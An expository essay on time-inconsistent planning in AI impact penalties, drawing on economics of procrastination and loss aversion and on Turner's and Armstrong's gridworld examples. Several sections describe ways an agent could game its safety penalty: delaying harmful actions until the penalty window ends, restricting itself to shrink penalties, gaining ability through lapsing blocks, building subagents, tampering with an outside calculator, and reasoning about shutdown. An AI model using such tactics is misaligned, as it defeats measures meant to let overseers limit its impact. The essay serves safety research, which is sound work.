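An agent can acquire foresight without being designed to have it. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies an agent that has to decide when to stop a random process, for example when to sell a share or leave a casino. The agent faces the same problem repeatedly and can observe what it actually did rather than what it planned. In the next round, each self chooses its best action assuming that later selves will behave as they did last time. The agent repeats this until its behaviour no longer changes.

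Hu and Zhou prove that in a problem with T periods this produces the sophisticated strategy after at most T − 1 rounds. At the last decision the naive agent has no later choices to predict, so it already makes the sophisticated choice. After one round it also makes the sophisticated choice at the second-to-last decision, and each further round corrects at least one more.

The same argument works for the walk, where one round is enough to reach the sophisticated solution. The agent has seen itself move at every step. With three or more steps left, it now expects its later selves to go at least as far as it wants, so it stands still. With one or two steps left, it moves. Likewise, an agent that remembers leaving the door open last time will stay at home this time.

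Hu and Zhou propose measuring an agent's inconsistency by the number of rounds. In a five-period gamble, an agent that distorts probabilities strongly needs two rounds, and an agent that distorts them mildly needs one. The number of rounds is a reasonable measure of how much the agent has to learn, but it doesn't measure harm. The walker needs only one round but loses 16 points because it is naive.

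In the gambling examples, the value of the agent's strategy rises as training proceeds, but it can also fall. In the tank example, the agent waits at the second step after one round, and its result drops from 10 to 1 by the first self's standard. A designer could cause either change by giving the agent a memory of its own past behaviour, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

Without a deadline, the training may never settle. If the agent with the growing prize starts by always waiting, then in the next round each self expects the others to wait, so every self chooses to collect immediately. In the round after that, each self expects the next to collect, so they all wait again. The agent alternates between these two policies for ever and reaches neither equilibrium.

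The process converges under suitable conditions. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) proves this for some problems in continuous time and finds that the equilibrium an agent reaches depends on its initial behaviour. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019) shows that, for a broad class of stopping problems, repeated reasoning of this kind can reach any equilibrium, given the right starting point. By contrast, Hu and Zhou's agent has a deadline, and it ends up with the sophisticated strategy even if it begins by tossing a coin at every step.

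Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume that improving the later part of a policy can't make the whole policy worse. This assumption can fail under a restarted penalty. For example, leaving the door open is better when judged from the doorstep but worse when judged from indoors. Lesmana and Pun therefore propose an algorithm that works backwards from the last step, choosing each action by the standard of the self that takes it while holding the later actions fixed. They prove that it ends at an equilibrium. They also note that nobody has established in what sense, if any, a popular algorithm for agents with another kind of inconsistent preference learns the best policy. If a designer trained an agent on a restarted penalty with standard tools, it would be hard to predict which kind of planner would result.

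### People whose reference point moves

Economists have studied a human counterpart of the moving baseline. People often judge an outcome against a reference point, such as the price they paid for a house, and losses relative to that point hurt them more than equal gains please them (*loss aversion*). The reference point can move while a person is still deciding, and whether this makes the person inconsistent depends on the same distinction that separates per-step from restarted penalties.

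Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren (2021), in *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents*, model someone who interviews job candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each for good. The reference point is the best candidate so far, so it can only rise. Hiring someone worth u after rejecting someone worth v, where v is higher, gives a utility of

u − λ(v − u)

where λ is the strength of the loss aversion. The employer knows the distribution from which each candidate's value comes, has to hire somebody, and anticipates the regret.

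Suppose λ is 1, the first candidate is worth 0.6, and the second will be worth 10 with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise. An unbiased employer rejects the first, because the second is worth 1 on average. The loss-averse employer also has a 0.9 probability of losing a further 0.6 if she waits, which reduces the value of waiting to 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, so she hires the first candidate.

A loss-averse employer in this model typically errs by hiring too early. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such an employer still secures, on average, at least 1/(λ + 1) of the value that an unbiased employer would, and at least 1/(λ + 2) of the value of the best candidate in hindsight. Neither guarantee can be improved. Adding a candidate to the front of the queue can also make a loss-averse employer's final choice worse, though never an unbiased employer's, because the loss-averse employer may settle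 early for fear of falling short of the standard that candidate sets.

But the employer doesn't change her mind. Kleinberg and colleagues include the best value so far in the state, so Bellman's equation still applies. Her reference point, like the baseline of a per-step penalty, depends only on her state when she decides, so her choices are biased but consistent over time.

In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009), the reference point is what the person recently expected. She gains or loses utility when she consumes more or less today than she expected, and also when she revises her expectations about the future, though news about the future may count for less. Her expectations must be realistic, so she can only expect to follow a plan that she would carry out. This is the equilibrium condition again, with her beliefs tied to the plan.

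Suppose she intends to spend half her money now and half next year. An unexpected unit of consumption gives her a gain of 1, the loss of an expected unit counts as −2, and news about next year carries a weight of γ. Near an equal split, moving a small amount from next year to this year barely changes the pleasure of consumption itself, so the surprise decides the matter. Each unit moved is worth

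1 − 2γ

If γ is 0.3, she gains 0.4 per unit by overspending, so she can't honestly expect to follow the equal split. She consumes more in the first year than she would have chosen if she could have committed herself. If γ is 0.6, she loses 0.2 per unit by overspending, so her loss aversion keeps her to the equal split. Kőszegi and Rabin compare a definite plan to a "bright-line commitment device". Uncertainty about her wealth weakens the effect, because she already expects that she might spend more or less.

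The woman compares her options with her plan, while the agent on the doorstep, whose baseline has restarted, compares them with doing nothing from now on. If the agent instead measured its impact against the outcome it had planned indoors, it would close the door, because leaving it open would carry a penalty of 3 and closing it would take an effort of only 1.

*A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) describes a gambler who enters a casino with one strategy and wants to switch to another after he starts playing. He typically plans to leave if he loses and continue if he wins. If he is naive, meaning he doesn't foresee that he will want to switch, he instead continues when he loses and leaves when he wins.

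Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, prove that such a gambler may never stop. They assume that he is naive, that small, lopsided bets are always available, and that he overweights small probabilities strongly enough to outweigh his loss aversion. At any level of wealth, he then has an attractive plan to leave after a small loss and otherwise play on for a large gain. After the small loss, a new plan of the same kind looks just as attractive. In a casino where the odds are against him, he plays until he is bankrupt.

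A gambler who foresees this behaves in the opposite way. Ebert and Strack's companion paper, *Never, Ever Getting Started*, concludes that he never gambles or invests, however high the expected gains. Huang and colleagues explain why. When he is close to his target, playing on offers a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, and he overweights the large loss. He would therefore leave before reaching the target. He knows beforehand that he wouldn't follow the plan that made gambling attractive, so he stays away. The low-reward door leads to the same two outcomes, since a naive planner sets out and regrets it by its original standard, while a sophisticated one never leaves.

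Both results depend on their assumptions. Huang and colleagues show that with other forms of probability weighting, naive and sophisticated gamblers may both start and later stop. *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) finds that even the naive gambler may stop if he can let chance decide, for example by tossing a coin. The available bets matter too. With only five even-odds bets, a gambler eventually runs out of ways to construct a lopsided bet, but Ebert and Strack calculate that a gambler who can bet on single numbers at roulette never stops, whatever the game's length.

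The gambler who keeps extending his plan behaves much like the naive walker, but for a different reason. He changes his mind because the probability of a given outcome changes as he plays, and he doesn't distort all probabilities in the same proportion. Ebert and Strack's proof works for any reference point, fixed or moving, so it isn't evidence that a moving reference point causes endless gambling. They note that it would if the reference point always equalled the gambler's current wealth and gains mattered more to him than equal losses, but they consider such preferences unrealistic for people. The walker comes close to having them, since its baseline is always the square it stands on and the reward for the next square always exceeds the penalty for moving there.

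## Why an agent may keep putting off its task

The naive walker never stops, because each new plan takes it a little further. An agent can also keep planning to act but never act. Whether it does so depends on how far ahead it looks, and on whether the last date it considers is fixed or moves forward with the agent. If the date is fixed, the agent may wait until just before it, but it will have planned to do so from the start. The agent may wait for ever if the date moves, while always intending to act soon.

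A moving baseline causes neither kind of delay. In the worked examples below, the agent acts at most once and nothing else changes the world, so all three baselines describe the same undisturbed world when the agent decides whether to act.

### Waiting for the end of the period

Suppose an agent plans over ten steps, ignores everything after them, and can act only once. Acting earns 5 and causes harm that subtracts 3 from its reward one step later, with no discounting. At any of the first nine steps, acting is worth 5 − 3 = 2. At the tenth step it is worth 5, because the harm arrives after the period has ended. The agent therefore waits nine steps and then acts.

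This agent passes the plan test. At step 6, as at the start, acting immediately is worth 2 and acting at step 10 is worth 5. A sophisticated planner would do the same, since its later selves would have no reason to change the plan.

If the penalty for the harm is only 3, the delay is mostly a nuisance. But if it is 8, acting is worth −3 at each of the first nine steps and 5 at the tenth, so the agent ends the period by doing something it would have refused to do at any earlier step. If another period follows, the harm occurs at its start, and the agent is never penalised for it.

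Turner raised this worry in 2018 about the design that divides time into long epochs. As the end of an epoch approaches, the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact, and Turner asked how much this would lead agents to wait. With an epoch of 100 years, the wait could in principle take up most of a century. Discounting shortens it. At a discount factor of 0.9, acting at once is worth 5 − 2.7 = 2.3, and acting at the very end, k steps from now, is worth 5 × 0.9ᵏ. Waiting is worth more only if k is 7 or less, so an agent with more than 7 steps left acts at once.

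Turner also described a more active version, in which the agent builds a mechanism to delay an impact until the epoch ends. A proposed safeguard would penalise any action that doesn't advance the agent's goal more than doing nothing would. This might stop the agent from building the mechanism, but it can't stop it from waiting, because waiting is doing nothing.

The designer also cannot just remove the end date. Turner expected the unit of impact, which scales every penalty, to shrink to zero if the epoch grew without limit. When the unit is zero, every action carries a prohibitive penalty, so the agent does nothing.

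### The dog in the corridor

Turner saw an agent wait in this way in a gridworld called "Beware of Dog", where the agent has to cross a dog's path to reach a goal without running over the dog. The agent planned using a simulator, and each of its auxiliary goals rewarded a single arrangement of the board. It stayed out of the dog's path until near the end of its plan, although it could have crossed earlier.

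Turner's explanation is that the penalty for each move comes from an inaction rollout, in which the agent makes the move and then stands still until the plan ends. Crossing without stopping would have little impact, but stopping in the dog's path would have a lot. Suppose the dog would reach the agent three steps after the agent enters its path. With eight steps left in the plan, the rollout includes the dog's arrival, so entering the path carries a large penalty. With two steps left, the rollout ends before the dog arrives, so the agent avoids that penalty.

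The agent waits because the penalty for the same move gets smaller. The sophisticated walker's four-step wait looks similar, but its purpose is to restrain the walker's later selves.

Turner considers it a merit of the design that it penalises plans that would do damage if someone switched the agent off halfway across. The end date weakens this protection. In the illustration, an agent that breaks down in the dog's path with two steps left is still there when the dog arrives, one step after the rollout has ended.

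Turner also tried a version that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning the values of actions by trial and error. This version could compare the results of waiting for just one step, so it could not account for a longer stop.

### A window that moves with the agent

Many planners have no fixed end date. They look a set number of steps ahead, and this window moves forward with each step.

In this example, the same action earns 5 and causes a harm of 3 one step later. The discount factor is 0.9, and the window covers three steps, including the current one.

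| When the agent acts | Reward | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Next step | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Last step of the window | 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 | Outside the window | 4.05 |

The naive agent plans to act at the last step. One step later, the window has moved far enough to include the harm that would follow. Acting at the planned step is now worth 2.07, while acting one step after it is worth 4.05. The agent therefore postpones the action by one step, and does the same at every later step. It never earns anything, although acting would have been worthwhile at every step.

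Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's discounting is time-consistent only if the weights it gives to future dates at one time are a constant multiple of the weights it gives them at any other time. At step 0, the agent in the example gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 0.9, 0.81 and 0. At step 1, it gives them 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The first two weights have grown by the same factor, but no factor turns 0 into 0.81, so the agent's discounting is not time-consistent.

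Turner considered replacing the fixed epoch with such a window and remarked that it "seems to be dynamically inconsistent". The example confirms this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also classifies a sliding horizon of fixed size as time-inconsistent and a fixed lifetime as consistent. It attributes the inconsistency to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

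The sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will do, and acts at once. If it expected its next self to act, waiting would be worth 2.07, less than the 2.3 it gets by acting now. If it expected nobody to act within the window, waiting would be worth nothing. Waiting is better only if the next self will hold back and the one after that will act. But the next self would then do better by acting than by leaving the task to its successor, so it wouldn't hold back. Acting at once is therefore the only equilibrium in which no self acts at random.

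By the first self's standard, the naive agent gets 0, the sophisticated agent 2.3 and the committed agent 4.05. The committed agent scores highest only because its score omits the harm it causes, which is the same. With the harm included, its score for acting at the third step is 4.05 − 2.19 = 1.86, so the sophisticated agent does best.

The inconsistency can even prevent harm. If the harm is 6, acting now is worth 5 − 5.4 = −0.4, but acting at the last step of the window is worth 4.05. The naive agent keeps planning to act later but never does. The sophisticated agent never acts either, because each of its selves would rather leave the action to another. Only the committed agent acts, much as the agent with a fixed end date would.

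In Lattimore and Hutter's example of the growing prize, a naive agent with a two-step window never collects anything, whereas an agent with no window and a discount factor of 0.9 takes the prize at the third step. They call the first agent's endless delay the worst behaviour that inconsistent discounting can cause. They point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and that serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few games have rewards like these. There is less reason to expect trouble to be rare for an agent with an impact penalty, since side effects often appear some time after the action that causes them.

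### How human procrastination differs

People usually put things off because effort seems larger when it is immediate. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the person counts everything after the current week at half its value. A time-consistent person would miss the first film. The naive person puts the report off each Saturday because the next week's film seems to be worth less than the current one (2.5 against 3, then 4 against 5, then 6.5 against 8), and she ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person writes the report on the second Saturday because she knows that otherwise she will miss the last film.

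The same bias makes people act too early when the pleasure is immediate. When the task is instead to use a coupon for one of the four films, a time-consistent person waits for the best one. A naive person gives in on the third Saturday, and a sophisticated person gives in on the first because she expects to give in later anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks like these, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one. The rolling window fits this pattern, but the walk doesn't, because there the sophisticated agent is the one that waits.

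*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) measures how much effort such delays can add. The paper represents a task as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose edges are steps, each requiring some effort. At every node, an agent with present bias β takes the first step of the path that seems to require the least effort, then recalculates.

Kleinberg and Oren's worst case adapts a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept meaning to send a package. Suppose finishing the task costs 1 today, the cost rises by half every day, waiting is free and β is 1/2. Tomorrow's cost always looks like three-quarters of today's, so the agent waits. If it has to finish 10 days from now, its cost is about 58. The ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any large graph with an exponential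 ratio must contain a large copy of Akerlof's structure. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirms their conjecture that this structure is the worst possible by proving a tight limit on the ratio for graphs without it.

An agent that foresees its own present bias can limit the extra cost that the bias causes. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that such a sophisticated agent never incurs more than 1/β times the minimum cost, however large the graph, so with β at 1/2 it incurs at most double. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one. When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the naive agent does better in the worst case. It always gets at least β times the best possible total, while the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share.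 Gravin (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, finds that when the bias changes from step to step, the worst ratio can be exponential or constant, depending on how the bias varies.

*Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2023) models agents that can start a task and then give up. An agent has a fixed time to reach a target, and the cost of a day's work rises faster than the amount done. Suppose it has two days to complete 6 units, the cost of a day's work is the square of the units done, the reward is 28 and β is 1/2. On the first day, the agent plans to do 2 units now and 4 tomorrow. This seems to cost 4 + 8 = 12, and the reward seems worth 14, so it starts. On the second day, the remaining 4 units cost 16 and the reward still seems worth 14, so it gives up. A time-consistent agent would have done 3 units a day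 at a total cost of 18 and collected the 28.

That model has no discounting apart from the present bias. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) add an ordinary discount factor δ and find that a lower δ makes giving up more likely. For each δ, if β is below a certain threshold, some combination of target and reward will make the agent quit halfway. With squared costs, their formulas put this threshold between 0.50 and 0.71 if δ is 1, and between 0.53 and 0.72 if δ is 0.9. Without present bias, the agent never quits halfway, whatever δ is.

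The biased worker and the agent with the rolling window both weight events by their distance from the present, and the weights don't shrink by a constant factor. A naive planner of either kind expects to act soon but finds, when the time comes, that waiting looks better again. The worker puts off the job because effort today weighs more than effort later, whereas the agent puts off its action because waiting moves the harm outside its window.

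This difference can reverse the behaviour. In the rolling-window example, the reward comes at once and the harm comes later. Suppose we remove the window and give the agent a present bias of 1/2. Acting now is worth 5 − 1.35 = 3.65 and waiting one step is worth about 1, so the agent acts immediately. It would do so even if the harm were 6, because half the discounted harm of 5.4 is still less than the reward of 5. A designer who treated all delay as present bias would therefore misidentify the cause of the delay in the rolling-window example.

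### Possible remedies

Since the window causes the delay, the obvious remedy is to lengthen it. If the window covers w steps, the naive agent postpones the action whenever

5γʷ⁻¹ > 5 − 3γ

The left side is the value of acting at the last step, and the right side is the value of acting now. With γ at 0.9, a window of nine steps is long enough to make the agent act at once. With γ at 0.99, the window must be 91 steps long. Without discounting, no window is long enough, because acting now is worth 2 and acting at the last step is always worth 5.

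This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's conclusion that cutting off a consistent discount function does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away. The distance needed depends on the task. If the harm in the example is 4.5 instead of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 requires 17 steps instead of nine. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

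An unlimited horizon can also cause endless delay. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can take up to n² days of holiday after working n days in a row. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If it will live for 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it lives forever and doesn't discount future rewards, another day of work always makes the available holiday longer, so it never stops working and gets no reward.

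The same work suggests weights that shrink as the date gets later, for example in proportion to 1/t² at step t. At step 100, the agent gives about half as much weight to step 141 as to the present, and it looks further ahead as time passes. These weights are time-consistent because they don't depend on when the agent makes its plan, and they never drop suddenly to zero. In the rolling-window example, an agent with these weights and no window acts at once.

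A designer who needs a short window can instead keep it for the task and calculate the penalty over a longer period. If the agent runs an inaction rollout past the end of the window, acting at the last step is worth 1.86 instead of 4.05, and the agent acts immediately. The rollout should run for the same number of steps after every action, wherever the action falls in the window. Harm that occurs after the rollout ends will still go unpenalised, but the agent will gain nothing by waiting.

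This would also stop the agent in "Beware of Dog" from exploiting the end of its plan. But the agent might then never reach the goal, because every rollout from the dog's path would be long enough to include the dog. It also wouldn't help with the growing prize, where the agent waits for a larger reward and there is no harm to count.

Turner discussed a third remedy, in which the operators commit to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting. An agent with an attainable utility penalty has a strong reason to avoid shutdown, which would change how well it could achieve almost every auxiliary goal. In the ten-step example, suppose the threat adds 6 to the penalty for acting late. Acting at the tenth step is then worth −1. If the harm reduces the value of acting early by 3, the agent acts early for a value of 2. If the harm reduces it by 8, the agent does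 nothing. The designer would want both results, but they depend on the shutdown coming soon enough for the agent to take it into account.

If the operators shut the agent down for idleness alone, preventing shutdown incurs a large penalty, as in Turner's off-switch example, because doing nothing would lead to shutdown. The agent may therefore let itself be shut down. Turner's rule avoids this because an agent that stays idle is safe from shutdown.

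Turner asked how far anyone could trust such a rule. One difficulty is that waiting is sometimes right. In *Incentives for procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) study an employer whose worker should wait when the job is unusually burdensome. If only the worker knows how burdensome it is, the employer often can't get a procrastinator to finish at the best time. The best available incentives typically punish delay more heavily as time passes.

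Punishing delay can be dangerous when the agent has an impact penalty. Suppose the designer of the rolling-window example adds a penalty of 1 for every idle step before the agent acts. If the penalty for the harm is 3, waiting until the last step is now worth 4.05 − 1.9 = 2.15, so even the naive agent acts at once, which is worth 2.3. But if the penalty for the harm is 6, the sophisticated agent, which would otherwise have done nothing, now acts too, because acting is worth −0.4 and staying idle throughout the window is worth −2.71.

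## Why an agent may pay to limit its own options

A threat of shutdown or a penalty for idleness changes how an agent acts, but an agent with an attainable utility penalty may also limit its own abilities. The attainable utility penalty depends on how well the agent could achieve goals it isn't pursuing, so the agent can lower it by making itself worse at them, and may give up some reward to do so.

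### A robot and two buttons

Armstrong's example in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* is a robot on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. It earns a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of p the first time the robot stands on a red button. The robot's own task does not reward standing on the red button.

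From n steps away, the best the robot could do at the auxiliary goal is to go straight to the red button, which is worth pγⁿ. If it moves from n steps away to m steps away, it therefore incurs a penalty of

p|γⁿ − γᵐ|

because doing nothing would have left it n steps away.

The robot starts seven steps from the red button and eight steps from the blue one. The direct route passes within three steps of the red button and ends seven steps from it. On the way in, the penalties add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷). On the way out they add up to the same amount again, since the penalty counts gains and losses alike. The direct route is therefore worth

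rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

The agent can also take a long route of 46 steps, on which its distance from the red button ranges from 7 to 30 steps. This route is worth rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then gives the robot a free action that prevents it from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. The fastest way to the red button is now to go to the square above it, wait until the block ends, and move south three times, which takes n + 3 turns. The robot incurs a one-time penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) for imposing the block. It can then walk directly to the blue button without further penalty, because wherever it stands, it would have to wait until the same turn to go south.

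Suppose γ is 0.8, r is 2, p is 1 and the block lasts 31 turns. Armstrong discounts the reward but not the penalties. An agent that maximised Turner and colleagues' penalised reward would discount both. The right-hand column shows this case, with the first action's penalty counted in full.

| Plan | Penalties undiscounted | Penalties discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | −0.27 | 0.03 |
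| Long route | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Blocking itself first is the robot's best plan in both columns.

Some of Armstrong's claims hold only for certain discount factors. He presents the long route as having a lower reward and a lower penalty, but its penalty is lower only if γ is below about 0.84. This doesn't matter much, because the robot has no reason to take the long route anyway. More seriously, with undiscounted penalties, the 31-turn block beats the direct route only if γ is below about 0.91. Above that, the block puts the red button so much further out of reach that the penalty for blocking outweighs the saving.

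A shorter block solves this. In the simplest layout that fits Armstrong's distances, the robot walks along a straight corridor, and the red button is three squares south of the midpoint. A 12-turn block is then just long enough. When the robot reaches the blue button, the block has four turns left, and the robot would need those four turns to walk back to the midpoint. This plan is worth 0.16. With p at 1, its penalty is lower than that of the direct route by

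γ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴)

which is positive for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The robot's reason to block itself is therefore less sensitive to the discount factor than Armstrong's version suggests.

Scaling the penalties doesn't remove this incentive either. Dividing each one by the attainable utility after doing nothing, as in Turner and colleagues' published formula, gives total penalties of 1.8 for the direct route and 0.83 for the 12-turn block.

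### Giving up moves it would never make

Armstrong's argument that this robot is time-inconsistent has four premises:

1. Outside game theory and anthropics, a time-consistent agent would not give up reward to restrict its later choices.
2. The robot's penalty depends on how well it could reach the red button, even though it has no reason to go there.
3. The robot can take an action that removes some of its later moves.
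4. The penalty for that action is smaller than the penalties it saves.

The arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Critics of the argument doubted that an agent would have such an action available, or that using it would show inconsistency.

At the start, the robot's best plan is to block itself, walk to the blue button and stay there, and the rest of that plan is still best at every later square. The block rules out only moves that the robot would not make later anyway. With discounted penalties, it walks the same eight squares whether or not it is blocked, yet it would still accept a loss of up to 0.10 to get the 31-turn block.

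Someone who sold the robot the block could not then charge it to remove the block. Removal would restore the robot's ability to reach the red button, and the penalty for that gain would be 0.21. The robot would refuse even if removal were free, so there is no cycle of trades.

However, the agent would give up more reward for a block if it had to use the corridor more often, because every unblocked trip past the midpoint incurs undiscounted penalties of 0.60, while a permanent block incurs a single penalty of 0.21.

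### What causes the incentive

Armstrong first presented the robot as evidence against the stepwise penalty in a comment on Vika's post about baselines. The stepwise baseline seemed a likely cause because it moves after every action, but he found the same incentive with both fixed baselines. The remaining explanations were the penalty's search over the agent's possible policies and the way the baseline is set at each step.

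In a follow-up, Stuart_Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, settles on the first explanation. He writes the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline state.

If the penalty doesn't depend on A, then in a given environment it depends only on the current state when the baseline is fixed, and only on the current and previous states when the baseline is stepwise. In both cases it is an ordinary reward, so the agent has no reason to restrict itself merely to change A.

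To check this with the robot, suppose the designer gives every square a fixed value of γⁿ, where n is the square's distance from the red button on the map, regardless of which moves the robot can make. The baseline is still stepwise, and the direct route still has a value of −0.27 with undiscounted penalties. But blocking south no longer changes any penalty, so the blocked robot would also score −0.27. The robot stays where it is and would gain nothing by blocking south.

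Changing which differences the penalty counts has more varied effects. These are the direct route's values with undiscounted penalties and the 31-turn block.

| What the penalty counts | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| Losses only | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gains only | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Signed differences | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The second row matters for relative reachability, which counts only losses and also contains a maximum over the agent's policies. The third row, which penalises only gains in ability, is the most troubling. A designer who worried mainly about agents becoming too powerful might choose this rule. The robot would then incur no penalty for imposing the block, and would give up as much as 0.30 to do so.

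Signed differences remove the incentive here, because any penalty or reward the robot receives on the way in is cancelled on the way out. However, they also reward an agent for becoming more capable if the penalty is for losses, or less capable if the penalty is for gains.

### A missing move or a locked gate

Stuart_Armstrong says that a penalty that ignores A makes the agent only "kinda" time-consistent, because the line between actions and states depends partly on how the situation is described.

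We can describe the robot's inability to go south by removing south from its set of actions, A, or by leaving A unchanged and adding a state in which the robot is on the same square but choosing south does the same as doing nothing. Under the second description, A never changes, so the penalty can't depend on a change in A. The robot is now technically time-consistent, because it puts its later self in a state where one action doesn't work instead of removing that action. Armstrong concludes that being a reward-maximiser isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

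Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, drew a different lesson from the same fact. A penalty based on attainable utility produces a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. Armstrong's robot seems to be an exception only because the block affects the penalty but isn't in the model of the environment. If the designer adds the block to the model, the state has to record whether the robot is blocked, and the reward then depends on this. Shah objects that, intuitively, nobody wants such a reward.

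Shah's description fits the robot better than "inconsistent" does. If we define the state as the robot's square and the number of turns left on the block, every transition has a fixed penalty, and the ordinary proof of time consistency applies. The robot blocks itself because blocking is the best action under its reward.

The redescription also shows that the restriction test is too broad to detect a fault by itself. A robot with an ordinary reward for sitting in a locked cell would give up some reward to lose its freedom of movement, and nobody would call its preferences unstable. Armstrong's robot is odd because the block benefits it only by lowering the penalty for the trip to the blue button, without making the button easier to reach or more valuable.

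### Whether an agent could do this

A commenter on the follow-up, sudhanshu_kasewa, questioned whether free self-restricting actions exist. If an agent can break its own legs, the designer's model of its actions should include that. Leaving it out would be a separate mistake from any in the reward.

The robot would still gain from imposing the 12-turn block if doing so took two turns. The blue button would come two steps later, but the plan would still be worth 0.04, which is better than staying put. The incentive also remains when the model includes the action, as Shah's version shows. Including it only makes the action easier to find for an agent that plans well.

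As a remedy, the commenter also suggested that something outside the agent compute the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. This works in the corridor, because the blocked robot's trip would still score −0.27 and the robot would have no reason to use the block. If the agent computes its own penalty, the commenter expects it to find ways to tamper with the calculation.

An outside calculator would have to determine what counts as a self-restriction. Suppose the robot shuts a steel gate across the passage to the red button. The gate limits the robot, so the calculator might ignore it. But the gate also blocks anyone else who needs the passage, which is the kind of side effect the penalty is meant to prevent. Armstrong's point about descriptions becomes a practical problem here, because the same gate both removes one of the robot's options and changes the world.

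A calculator that did take restrictions into account would have the opposite problem. The commenter imagines an agent that sends the calculator a message promising always to follow the lowest-penalty policy that achieves its goal. If the calculator accepts the message as true, it excludes all the high-penalty actions from its calculation, and the agent avoids the penalty. The promise could be sincere, since the agent may never have intended to take those actions.

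### Restrictions that last and restrictions that lapse

In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Turner agreed that the example showed a key problem. He added that an agent with any of the usual baselines may give up reward to restrict itself if completing its task would also make it better at an auxiliary goal. He didn't think this was always a fault, because an agent might give up reward to gain power in a narrow, specialised form instead of in general, and designers would want it to do so.

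For example, an agent that needs a spare part could ask for access to a company's bank account, which would help it achieve many other goals, or for a voucher that buys only that part and would help with almost no other goal. The penalty works as intended if the agent gives up a small discount to use the voucher.

The voucher stays narrow after the agent has used it, whereas the robot's block wears off. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs no penalty when the block ends, because the block would also have ended if the robot had done nothing.

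An agent can use this to gain ability with almost no penalty. Suppose the robot's task is to stand at the midpoint of the corridor, three steps from the red button. Walking there without a block raises its attainable utility for the red button from 0.21 to 0.51, which carries a penalty of 0.30. Now suppose it first blocks south for five turns. This delays its earliest possible arrival at the red button from seven turns to eight, for a penalty of 0.04. The four moves to the midpoint don't change that arrival time, so they carry no penalty. One turn later the block ends, and the robot's attainable utility for the red button is 0.51.

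The stepwise reset therefore makes the incentive more dangerous, although it doesn't create the incentive. The robot has the same position and abilities as if it had never blocked itself, but it has avoided most of the penalty.

An inaction rollout would reveal the gain if it ran past the end of the block. But if the designer compares attainable utilities after a fixed number of turns of inaction, the robot can lengthen the block by that number and again incur a penalty of only 0.04. Armstrong suggested that a rollout would also discount every penalty once for each step. Turner replied that it adds no discount, because both forecasts cover the same number of steps before the comparison.

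Turner also thought that a solution would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents, which are agents that another agent builds to act on its behalf. Suppose an agent builds a powerful machine to carry out its task and arranges for the machine not to help it with anything else. The agent is then hardly better at its auxiliary goals, so its attainable utility barely changes. The penalty stays small because it measures what the agent could do rather than what the machine could do.

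The same limitation affects other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility do not account for who controls whether a state comes about. An assistant could steadily reduce a bystander's influence over the future without changing a reachability measure, as long as the states stayed accessible. The paper instead measures the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry about what happens next. An assistant penalised for reducing this empowerment would gain by restricting itself only if the restriction left the bystander with more influence.

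Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment as a measure of an agent's impact because it is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the available actions.

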